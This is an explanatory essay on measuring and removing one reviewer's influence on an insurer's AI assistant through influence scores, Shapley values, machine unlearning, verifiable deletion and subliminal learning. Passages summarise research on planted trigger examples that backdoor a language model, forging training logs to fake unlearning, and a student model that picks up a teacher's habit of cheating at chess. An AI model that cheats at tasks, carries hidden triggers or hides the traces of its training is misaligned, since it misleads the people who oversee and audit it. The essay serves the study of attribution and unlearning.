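Influence scores can detect traces of how someone weighs an answer's qualities, at least when that weighting amounts to four numbers and someone supplies examples of the target. Real reviewers also disagree about how correct or coherent an answer is, which the simulation ruled out. Bob labeled the entire training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether one reviewer's effect can be separated from the effects of nineteen others.

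An insurer could use the same design, though. It could keep fifty of Mara's comparisons out of training and estimate how much each remaining comparison, hers or anyone else's, improves the model's predictions of those fifty. If her colleagues' comparisons scored as high as her own, much of the model's ability to decide like Mara would have come from them.

### Do the scores point to the right examples?

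Few studies have checked whether the examples with the highest influence scores are the ones that taught a model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They removed every training sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction, or the entities in a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test items that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong, because the removed sentences had evidently made the difference on those items. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each item were among those removed.

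| What the model had to learn | Example | Best share of removed sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars," not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions, and words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself," not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a general corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
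| Facts, from Wikipedia | Paris is the capital of France | 26% |

These models are small by current standards, and the rankings relied on comparing a right sentence with a wrong one, a pair an investigator wouldn't normally have. Even so, keyword search found the sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, while the best influence method reached only 30 percent.

Most of the other high-scoring sentences in the grammar tests were still relevant. A model can learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee." For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. Removing the sentences that supported the facts also had surprisingly little effect. In the general corpus, accuracy on facts with enough support in the training data fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 percent.

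Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that seemed likely to depend on particular sentences. Mara's wariness of tidy paperwork is a much less promising case, since thousands of other comparisons relate to it indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

Deleting influential examples may not change the behavior much either. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models learn to decline unanswerable questions. They took the 2.5 percent of training examples with the most influence on this behavior and either deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went the wrong way. Keeping the questions in those examples but rewriting the answers shifted the models' behavior strongly in the intended direction, and more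 than rewriting random examples did.

Mara's withdrawal concerns only what the assistant would be like if she had never judged certain claims. It might be much the same, even though it might now be very different if she had judged those claims the other way.

### Which model without Mara?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities, not only because they approximate badly. Each method depends on a choice of which behavior to measure, what change to make to a training example, and how the model adjusts afterwards. They tested this on an image classifier simple enough that they could calculate the answers exactly. Removing an example and increasing its weight still produced different rankings of the most important examples. Rankings based on one further training step were almost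 unrelated to rankings based on letting the model settle again.

The choice of behavior mattered just as much in a language model. Li and colleagues trained one on science questions, after giving some examples a wrong answer and others an explanation that didn't fit. At finding the wrong answers, measures based on the answer scored between 0.64 and 0.94 out of 1, while measures based on the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13. Measures based on the explanation did better at finding the mismatched explanations. Mara could likewise have a large effect on the reasons in a denial letter and almost none on whether the claim is denied, in which case a company that measured only decisions would miss most of her effect.

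With the right measure, attribution can work very well. Li and colleagues also planted examples to teach the model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared in a certain context, and it did so 80.9 percent of the time. Removing the tenth of the training data that their best method ranked highest cut this rate to about 5 percent. But only the planted examples taught that behavior, whereas a habit of judgment that twenty reviewers partly share doesn't come from such a small set of sources.

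Mara's withdrawal settles some of these choices. The company should compare its model with one fully retrained without anything she contributed. Mara should have a say in which behaviors the company tests, since it could otherwise pick the ones where she made no difference.

Retraining doesn't produce a single answer, however. Developers start from partly random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs on identical data give different models. This randomness can also change influence estimates substantially. In *f-INE* (2025), the same training example received a high influence score when the model saw it early and a much lower one when the model saw it late. Without Mara, the company could therefore have had any of a range of assistants.

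*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the whole range of models that training can produce with and without an example. It reports that removing some examples barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between training runs. Suppose Mara was the only reviewer who compared claims for flooded basements. Assistants trained with her comparisons might all give such a claim an even chance of approval, while half of those retrained without them might approve it and half deny it. The average chance of approval would be the same, but a claimant's outcome would now depend on which training run produced the assistant.

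The alternative is to hold the randomness fixed and estimate Mara's effect on the one model that the company actually runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used *MAGIC*, which calculates the influence function through the entire training process, to predict the effects of dropping random one-percent subsets of the training data. Their predictions had a correlation with the true results of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model with two billion weights. Mara's comparisons are five percent of the data and far from a random sample, so a prediction about her would probably be less accurate. It would still be the more relevant figure for whether the present assistant uses her judgment. For restoration, the range of retrained models matters more, because the company would have to train a new one.

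Methods that follow the training path estimate how leaving an example out of one training step would carry through all the later steps, so they need an accurate account of that path. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, traced the largest avoidable error to a mismatch in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The usual formulas assume the simplest rule, but most developers use AdamW, which also uses past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Correcting the formula raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 in one GPT-2 model. In a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 when training took small steps, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 when it took larger ones.

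The remaining error grows with the size of the training steps and the number that come after the example. An insurer would therefore need to have kept the training settings and the order of the data, and its estimates would be least accurate for the comparisons used earliest in training.

A company that wants to measure Mara's effect might do best to retrain its reward model several times with her comparisons and several times without them. It could then check whether the two groups of models differ from each other more than models within the same group do, especially on the kinds of claims where she disagreed with her colleagues.

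### When reviewers agree

Even perfect retraining can give a misleading answer if several people taught the model the same thing. Suppose Mara and three colleagues would approve a certain type of late claim, a fifth reviewer would deny it, and the assistant follows the majority. If any one reviewer is removed, the assistant still approves the claim, so every reviewer's leave-one-out effect is zero. But if all four who would approve it are removed, the assistant denies it.

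Once a few reviewers' comparisons have trained a reward model to prefer approval, further comparisons that agree have small gradients, so adding up individual effects gives a poor estimate of the group's effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples, which is positive when both push the measured behavior in similar ways. In six tests, the resulting estimates tracked the results of retraining without a whole group substantially better than simple sums did. A sum can also hide disagreement within one person's work. If half of Mara's comparisons favor late claimants and half count against them, her total might be near zero even though both halves affect the model. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) examines hidden structure of this kind within groups and cautions against treating influence estimates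 as definitive evidence about individual examples.

Redundancy also makes the sources harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents had supplied each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from one to fifty, the share of those documents recovered by TRAK, a leading method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share recovered by EK-FAC, another leading method, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues reversed much of this decline by removing the factor that shrinks the gradient of confident predictions and counting only the most relevant words in each document. These changes raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

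A method that finds all fifty documents identifies who taught the model the fact, but it doesn't measure the leave-one-out effect. Removing any one of those documents would still change the model very little.

The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, divides credit when contributions overlap. To calculate it, we add the five reviewers to the panel one at a time, credit each with any change in the outcome when they join, and average over all possible orders. Mara and the other three who approve each get 0.3. The dissenter gets −0.2, because in one-fifth of the orders they join just after a single approver and tie the vote. The five values add up to 1, the difference between approval and denial.

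Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the idea to training data, partly so that people could receive fair payment for theirs. (Zou is the scientist who received UK Biobank's email about withdrawn participants.) If $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the set of contributions $S$, and $D$ contains all $n$ contributions, the value of contribution $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

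Under one proposal, a fair measure must meet three conditions. A contribution that doesn't change performance in any combination gets a value of zero, two contributions that always add the same amount get equal values, and when performance scores are added together, a contribution's value for the total is the sum of its values for each score. The leave-one-out effect fails this test because it measures a contribution only when it is added last, after all the others.

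Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with each contributor. If an insurer treated the work of each of its twenty reviewers as one contribution, it would have to train a model on each of about a million combinations. Ghorbani and Zou instead add contributions in randomly sampled orders, stopping each run when further data adds little to the model's performance.

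Treating equal contributions equally can also be unfair. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that someone who copies another person's data takes part of its value, even though the copy adds nothing. If Mara trained three of her colleagues, their comparisons could reduce her share in the same way. The paper proposes accounting for which data came from which, so that the original contributor gets the value of the original and the later contributor gets only the value of what they added. One can sometimes trace this in a dataset, but it is harder to trace what Mara's colleagues learned from her, because they also learned from manuals, claimants and one another.

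### Is nothing owed if the effect is zero?

If the company tells Mara that her measured effect is zero, she should ask how it was measured, because she may still have made a difference. Her comparisons may matter on unusual claims that the company didn't test, even if all the reviewers agree on routine ones. The estimate may also be poor, or the effect may be smaller than the variation between training runs.

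Even if the effect is zero, and any assistant trained without Mara would behave the same way, the company must still stop collecting her work and using her records, because those duties never depended on how much she changed the model. Payment doesn't depend on the size of her effect in any simple way either. A hospital pays a second radiologist who reads a scan and agrees with the first, because the agreement makes the diagnosis safer to act on. Mara's redundant comparisons similarly gave the company more reason to trust its assistant, and the company couldn't have known in advance that they would be redundant.

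Shapley values reflect some of this, but they would be a strange basis for pay. The reviewer who dissented has a negative value if the company measures how often the assistant approves that type of claim, but doesn't owe the company money for an honest judgment. The value would be positive if the company instead measured how often the assistant correctly denies claims and the dissenter was right.

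If only Mara withdraws, the assistant doesn't seem to have to change, because her colleagues still permit the use of their work and that work is enough to produce the same decisions. But if the other three who approved then withdraw too, the company could truthfully tell each of the four that the assistant would behave the same if only that person's work were missing. The company would then have refused four valid withdrawals and kept a behavior that nobody who taught it still permits.

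The test therefore has to cover everyone who has withdrawn, as a group. In the panel of five, the assistant could stay as it was if one or two approvers withdrew, but a third withdrawal would produce a tie, and the company would have to stop relying on their judgment. Each new withdrawal can strengthen the claims of people who left earlier, so the company can't measure Mara's effect only once.

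## Can that effect be removed from a trained model?

If Mara's comparisons do change what the assistant does, the company can discard the assistant and train a new one on the other 57,000. This reliably removes their effect, but the company would have to pay for retraining each time a reviewer withdrew. *Machine unlearning* is meant to achieve the same result more cheaply by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used certain data.

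### The standard of a retrained model

Researchers usually judge an unlearned model by comparing it with one trained from scratch on the remaining data. *Retrain equivalence* is the standard that the two should match. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, express it as a distance. If $\theta_u$ stands for the weights of the unlearned model and $\theta_r$ for those of the retrained one, the tester gives both models the same $m$ test cases and averages the squared differences between their predictions:

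$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\|\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i)\big\|^2$$

Retrain equivalence holds if the distance is below a chosen tolerance. Suppose the company tests two late claims. The unlearned assistant gives them a 0.7 and 0.4 chance of approval, and the retrained one gives 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is then 0.005.

Two training runs on identical data give different models, so stricter definitions compare the whole range of models that unlearning can produce with the range that retraining can produce. Unlearning is *exact* if every outcome is equally likely under both. It is *certified* if someone has proved that the two ranges are close in a particular sense. For any set $S$ of possible models, such as all those that would approve a certain claim,

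$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 11 percent likelier under one process than under the other. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, an outcome could be 148 times as likely, and the guarantee means little. Other *approximate* methods aim at the same target without any proof of how close they come.

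It is hard to prove that the data's effect has been removed from a neural network. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) notes that most certified methods require a bowl-shaped loss, and only a handful work for neural networks. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) cites a proof that exact unlearning can require the developer to store the entire dataset even for a linear classifier, which separates two categories with a straight boundary.

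Lu and her coauthors propose a weaker guarantee, which protects withdrawn data only against someone who can see what the system still stores. If a developer trained on a small selected subset and discarded the rest, they wouldn't have to change anything when someone whose data was outside the subset withdrew. That seems good enough for Mara, because comparisons outside the subset could have affected the assistant only by influencing the selection.

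Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested various unlearning methods. They trained a model many times, each time including a random half of certain batches of data, and then used an unlearning method to remove those batches. An auditor tried to guess from the resulting model which batches had been included. The auditor's success rate gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, and it should be no better than chance if unlearning works. On a set of images and on text by Shakespeare, two certified methods gave very small bounds. The uncertified methods, including those that reverse training, often gave bounds above 50 or 60. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 allows a ratio of more than a billion trillion.

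Such an audit can show that unlearning failed, but it can't confirm that it succeeded. A large $\varepsilon$ means only that a detectable trace remains, and that trace might not change the outcome of any claim.

### Pushing the model away from her answers

The simplest uncertified method is *gradient ascent*, which runs training in reverse. To unlearn Mara's case notes, the software gives the assistant a claim, measures how probable each word of her note is, and adjusts the weights to make the note less probable. It works through all 200 notes and stops after a fixed number of steps. The method takes little compute because it needs only the withdrawn data. Yu and colleagues call such methods *local*.

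Gradient ascent pushes down the log-odds of a word with probability $p$ with strength $1-p$, so the push gets stronger as the word becomes less likely. The strength is 0.1 when the word is 90 percent likely and 0.9 when it is 10 percent likely. The method has no built-in stopping point, and running it for long enough ruins the model's other abilities.

*Negative preference optimization* weakens the push over time. It treats each withdrawn answer as the rejected half of a comparison that has no chosen half. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the current probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability before unlearning began, the loss for one answer is

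$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the push fades. Call the ratio of the two probabilities $r$. Differentiating the loss shows that the push is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times that of gradient ascent. At the start $r$ is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. If $\beta$ is 1, the factor has fallen to 0.18 by the time the note is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. A variant called SimNPO leaves out the reference model, so its push depends only on how likely the answer is now.

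Neither method directly targets the model that retraining without Mara's notes would produce. That model would still reach many of her conclusions, because other reviewers reach them too. Suppose it would question a certain claim 30 percent of the time, while the present assistant does so 60 percent of the time. If unlearning lowers the present assistant's rate to 5 percent, her work still affects it, because it now avoids her conclusion more than it would have if it had never trained on her notes.

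### Unlearning comparisons

Mara's 3,000 comparisons need a different procedure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the assistant can't unlearn a comparison directly, because it produces one answer at a time and a comparison involves two. (This obstacle largely disappears with direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on the pairs themselves.) Their method changes the reward model first, then the assistant.

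In the first stage, the software starts from the trained reward model and makes the unwanted comparisons less likely:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta_t, \mathcal{S})$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of comparisons to unlearn, $L$ is their log-likelihood and $\alpha$ is the step size. For Mara's comparisons, each step would tend to narrow the gap between the scores of the answer she chose and the one she rejected.

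In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well under the changed reward model. It does this only for selected prompts, and a penalty keeps the assistant close to its old behavior on the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{fix}},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_{\theta_u}(x,y)\big] - \bar\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{keep}}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

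The old assistant is $\pi_0$, the new one is $\pi$, and $r_{\theta_u}$ is the score from the changed reward model. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two assistants' answer probabilities differ, and $\bar\beta$ sets the weight given to that difference.

Liu and colleagues designed this method to repair bad answers. They had an assistant answer 500 prompts and picked out the unsatisfactory answers. They traced each one to training comparisons close to it in the reward model's internal representation, and unlearned those comparisons. In one test with a small model, GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant's answers to those of its starting model 68 percent of the time before the repair and 78.5 percent afterward.

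But these tests measured the quality of the answers, not how close the assistant came to a retrained one. Liu and colleagues even consider it a drawback of retraining that it would remove the comparisons' influence everywhere, including on prompts where that influence helps. Mara is asking for that complete removal. If the company used this method on her comparisons, the penalty in the second stage would, by design, preserve her effect on every prompt outside the selected set.

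The first stage can also go too far, because its push on a comparison gets stronger as Mara's choice loses its lead in the reward model's scores. If her colleagues' comparisons alone would have given her choice a lead of 1.5 points, the stage should stop when the lead falls to 1.5. If it keeps going, the reward model will eventually score the letters she rejected above the ones she chose.

### Why the order of training matters

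Liu and colleagues reason that training built the reward model by adding gradients, so applying negative gradients should remove the contribution. But a gradient calculated on the finished model differs from the one training originally used, and other training may have followed.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Each training stage moves the weight halfway toward that stage's target, which is $a$ for Mara's data, A, and $b$ for her colleagues' data, B.

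| Training | After the first stage | After the second stage | Change needed to remove A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $a/2$ | $a/4 + b/2$ | $-a/4$ |
| B, then A | $b/2$ | $a/2 + b/4$ | $b/4 - a/2$ |
| B only | $b/2$ | none | none |

If Mara's data came first, later training has already halved her effect, and the company should subtract the remaining half. If her data came last, the company must also restore the part of her colleagues' contribution that training on her data overwrote, so the right correction depends on $b$.

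The finished weight and Mara's data aren't enough to determine the right correction. Suppose $a$ is 8. If Mara's data came first and $b$ is 12, the weight ends at 8 but should be 6. If her data came last and $b$ is 16, the weight also ends at 8, which is already correct. A rule that uses only the finished weight and Mara's data would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

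Yu and colleagues proved a related result for linear regression with more weights than data points. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and each stage also pulls the weights toward where the previous stage left them. Both models then go through identical gradient ascent. With a single weight and one withdrawn example with input $x$ and target $y$, a step of size $\eta$ is

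$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 2\eta x\,(x\theta - y)$$

When we subtract one model's step from the other's, $y$ cancels out, and the difference between the models is multiplied by $1 + 2\eta x^2$ at each step. If that factor is 1.1, the difference grows 117-fold in 50 steps. The general theorem has the same form. After enough steps $t$, the distance between the two models' predictions is at least a constant times $(1+\rho)^{2t}$, where $\rho$ is positive and depends on the withdrawn data and the step size. Because the two models move apart without limit, they can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

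Gradient ascent ruins any model in this setting if it runs long enough, so the theorem alone needn't worry a company that plans to stop early. Yu and colleagues therefore tested what happens to language models in the first few steps. They took five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights, and fine-tuned each in four stages, which covered following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, placing the refusal stage first, second, third or fourth and keeping the other stages in the same order, so all four versions had the same retrained target. They then used gradient ascent, negative preference optimization or SimNPO to unlearn the refusals in each version.

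The versions diverged within a few steps, even when two of them started with nearly identical predictions. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in grade-school mathematics varied by over 20 percent depending on the order of training. In almost every case, the refusals faded most slowly when the model had learned them last. When gradient ascent was applied to the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusals had come first and by only 2.9 if they had come last. In the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent made refusals slightly more likely if they had come last. With these methods, then, Mara's notes seem to be hardest for a company to remove straight after training on them.

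This experiment is more relevant to Mara's case than one about facts would be, because the model learned a disposition from the withdrawn data. It learned from 4,500 examples to decline a whole class of requests, much as the assistant learned to query a class of claims. However, every refusal began with the same apology, so the refusals are far easier to detect than the assistant's wariness of tidy paperwork.

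A smaller experiment by the same team tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also removes another wording with the same meaning. A model learned two differently worded harmful answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, along with a refusal, and then unlearned one of the wordings. Only that wording became unlikely with four of the six training orders, while both became unlikely with the other two. The assistant could likewise stop writing Mara's sentences but still reach her conclusions, and a company that searched only for the sentences would conclude that the unlearning had worked.

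The result doesn't cover methods that use the retained data, designs prepared before training, or certified procedures that assume more access to the model or its data. An insurer could use some of these because it still has the other 57,000 comparisons and perhaps its training logs. But the retained data isn't enough by itself. In the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on it did badly, while a certified version that adds noise did well. Removed behavior can also return after further training, so the insurer would have to retest the assistant after each update.

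### When colleagues taught the same thing

Even retraining may leave the assistant largely unchanged if Mara's colleagues share her habits. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a failure of unlearning, arguing that unlearning should remove a sample's entire influence, including any that persists through similar samples.

Researchers trained image models on datasets that included several altered versions of each chosen image, then retrained the models without the original. They tried to recover the original using a technique that reconstructs training images from a model. After retraining, the technique still produced something very similar to the original if the altered versions were in the data, but could not recover it if they were absent. The researchers also tested eight unlearning methods on language models, using questions and answers with many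 paraphrases. When the paraphrases were left in the data, the models could still answer the questions they were supposed to have unlearned.

The remaining influence comes from the altered versions, so it is odd to call it the influence of the original image. Whether the altered versions should also be removed depends on where they came from. The team made them by altering or paraphrasing the originals, so someone who withdraws an original has a good claim to have them removed too. If Mara's company had paraphrased each of her notes ten times to enlarge its training set, it should remove all the paraphrases. But a comparison that a colleague made independently is the colleague's contribution, however closely it matches one of Mara's.

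Xu and colleagues suggest removing the most similar images along with the target. This could make sense for a photograph, because a near-duplicate exposes the same person. If the company did this with Mara's comparisons, it would discard the work of colleagues who agree with her and have not withdrawn consent. The assistant might then treat late claimants more harshly than the remaining reviewers would.

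Agreement among reviewers also makes it harder for Mara or anyone else to check the company's work, because an assistant that was never retrained could decide every test claim the same way as one that was retrained properly.

### Proving that the data are gone

Inspecting the weights can't settle the matter either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can produce the same model, or models that differ by no more than ordinary calculation error. A training step usually uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples. Gradients of 2 and 4 average to 3, and so do gradients of 1 and 5. A batch containing one of Mara's comparisons can therefore move a weight by the same amount as a batch containing only her colleagues' work.

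A dishonest company could therefore replace every batch that included Mara's work in the log of its real training run with another that has nearly the same effect. The edited log would still lead to the existing assistant, and an auditor who repeated the calculations would find nothing wrong. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*, and their experiments showed that it is feasible with standard models and datasets.

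Thudi and colleagues compare a model to a Lego castle made from blocks that friends have lent. One friend wants a block back, and the builder has an identical, unused block from someone else. Returning the spare and leaving the castle alone may be acceptable, but then a builder who is good at painting could make any spare block look like the missing one and claim never to have used the original. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. A company can show an auditor that it carried out a suitable procedure correctly, but it can't prove from the finished weights that it never used Mara's comparisons.

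Later work tries to make the procedure checkable without exposing everyone's data. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a commitment to its dataset, which keeps the contents secret but prevents later changes. After Mara withdraws, the company retrains the model and proves that the new one came from the dataset it committed to, with only her comparisons removed. To prevent forging, a random process that outsiders can verify chooses the training batches, so the company can't pick convenient ones.

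Near-duplicates are still a problem, because a batch that contains one can have almost the same effect as the original, no matter who chose the batch. Wang and colleagues propose that the company flag retained examples whose effect on the weights closely matches that of the withdrawn data. In Mara's case, this would flag both hidden copies of her work and the honest work of colleagues who agreed with her, and someone would have to tell them apart.

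Such a proof also covers only the sealed dataset. It can't show that the company removed every paraphrase of Mara's notes or stopped running the old assistant. Mara would need an auditor who could inspect the company's systems as well as the proof.

### What a deletion can reveal about others

Removing one person's data can expose someone else's. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, give an example using a median. Suppose five reviewers privately suggest payments of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 thousand dollars, and the company publishes the median, 5. The reviewer who suggested 9 then withdraws. If the company publishes the lower of the two middle values when the number of suggestions is even, it now publishes 3. This reveals a colleague's suggestion that nobody outside the company could have known before.

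The median reveals somebody's value even before any deletion, so the choice of statistic may be to blame for the leak. Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider statistics that a company can publish safely once. In one attack, the statistic is the number of different values whose count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker starts with a multiple of three copies of every possible value and deletes two copies of one of them. The remaining copies leave a remainder of 1, so the published figure goes up by one only if another person's record also contains that value. By repeating this for different sets of values, the attacker can work out nearly everything in the other people's data, even if each published figure includes a little noise.

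That attack requires a great many deletions. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for another task, an attacker who controls only a handful of records could reconstruct almost the whole dataset if the company retrains perfectly after each deletion. The tasks are artificial, and the attacker must see the result after every deletion, but these attacks show that retrain equivalence doesn't by itself protect privacy. Cohen and colleagues propose that whoever requests a deletion should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the original model and the deleted records reveal.

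A follow-up by Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, describes retraining as a form of data maintenance that needs a separate privacy guarantee. It combines retraining with *differential privacy*, which adds enough randomness that no single record noticeably changes what the public sees, and applies that limit to the whole series of releases. For sums, histograms and some kinds of clustering, adding deletion reduces accuracy essentially no more than privacy already does. For counting the distinct values in a dataset, it can reduce accuracy a good deal further. None of these tasks closely resembles training a claims assistant.

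At an insurer, Mara herself may be most at risk. Anyone who can use both the old assistant and the new one can compare their decisions and see where her judgment made a difference. Her colleagues become more exposed as others leave, because each new version depends on fewer people. The company could reduce the risk by cutting off access to old versions. It could also handle several withdrawals together, but then Mara would have to wait for the next batch.

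### Models trained on the assistant's answers

The company must also deal with the smaller model, which learned from the assistant's answers. When developers build models from one another, removing the influence of data from one means updating every model descended from it, according to *Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (2024). *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) adds that unless the developer prepared for this before training, any change to the teacher model means fully retraining the student, the model trained on its answers. The company would have to retrain the reward model and the assistant, have the new assistant write answers, and train a new smaller model on those.

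It might try to save money by deleting only the old answers that seem to reflect Mara's judgment and keeping the rest. Research on *subliminal learning* gives reason to doubt that this would work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) traces the standard experiment to Cloud and colleagues in 2025. Researchers give a teacher model some trait, such as a love of cats, ask it for something unrelated, such as lists of numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the results. The student often acquires the love of cats, although cats never appear in its training data.

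Early experiments mostly used simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills and conditional habits can pass to a student in the same way. One teacher learned to count letters in a string of words, then answered ordinary questions unrelated to counting or spelling. After training on those answers, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the teacher.

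Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and then produced lists of numbers. A student trained on these lists answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none of those with men's names. This result is the most relevant to Mara, because her judgment is also a habit of responding to particular cues. In a third experiment, a student trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of its games, up from 10.9 percent before training.

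The students always fell short of their teachers, and some results depended on favorable conditions. Dubiński and colleagues also taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student picked up part of this skill only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words. When it trained only on the words the teacher chose, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their content. In all these experiments, the researchers trained only an adapter for each student, using a method called LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to that method. Even if that is right, the effect would still matter to the many companies that use adapters.

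Transfer also works most reliably when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored tigers chose tigers 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.4 percent for a Qwen model without that training. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites recent evidence that traits can pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions. Filtering may also become more precise. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which most of the transfer disappeared when researchers masked the few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words.

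A model can even pick up a trait from scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, a judge model with a favorite animal scored them, and reinforcement learning trained the student to score higher. The student saw only its own lists and the scores. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, animal pair and type of list, the student clearly shifted toward the judge's favorite animal. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed the part of the score that differed between judges with different favorites.

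The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7 percent, and the animals the student named when asked hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family. But when they used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those dispositions appeared in the student's answers. A reward model also trains an assistant through scores, so Mara's preferences might affect the assistant's answers to prompts that have nothing to do with insurance, where the company wouldn't think to look.

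Mara's smaller model may come from a different base model than the assistant, which would make subliminal learning less likely. That helps her very little, because the smaller model learned from decisions about claims, and any model can learn to distrust tidy paperwork by reading hundreds of letters that question it. After replacing the smaller model, the company should also delete the old assistant's answers, since any model it later trains on them would learn from Mara again.

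## Can a system be built so that contributions stay removable?

Removing Mara's influence is hard mainly because the company mixed her comparisons with everyone else's before it had any reason to take them out. It could have planned for withdrawals and kept each reviewer's work separate from the start. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer, told UW School of Law in an interview that such designs give the strongest guarantee of removal. They also require a developer to make decisions before training and to know where its data came from, and Hutson sees little incentive for companies to take on that expense.

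### Separate models for separate data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed the best-known design, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data into *shards*, trains a separate model on each one, and passes no information between the models. For each new case, every model gives an answer and the system uses the majority answer. If someone withdraws a training example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This meets the retrain equivalence standard exactly, because retraining produces the same range of models as training without the example from the start.

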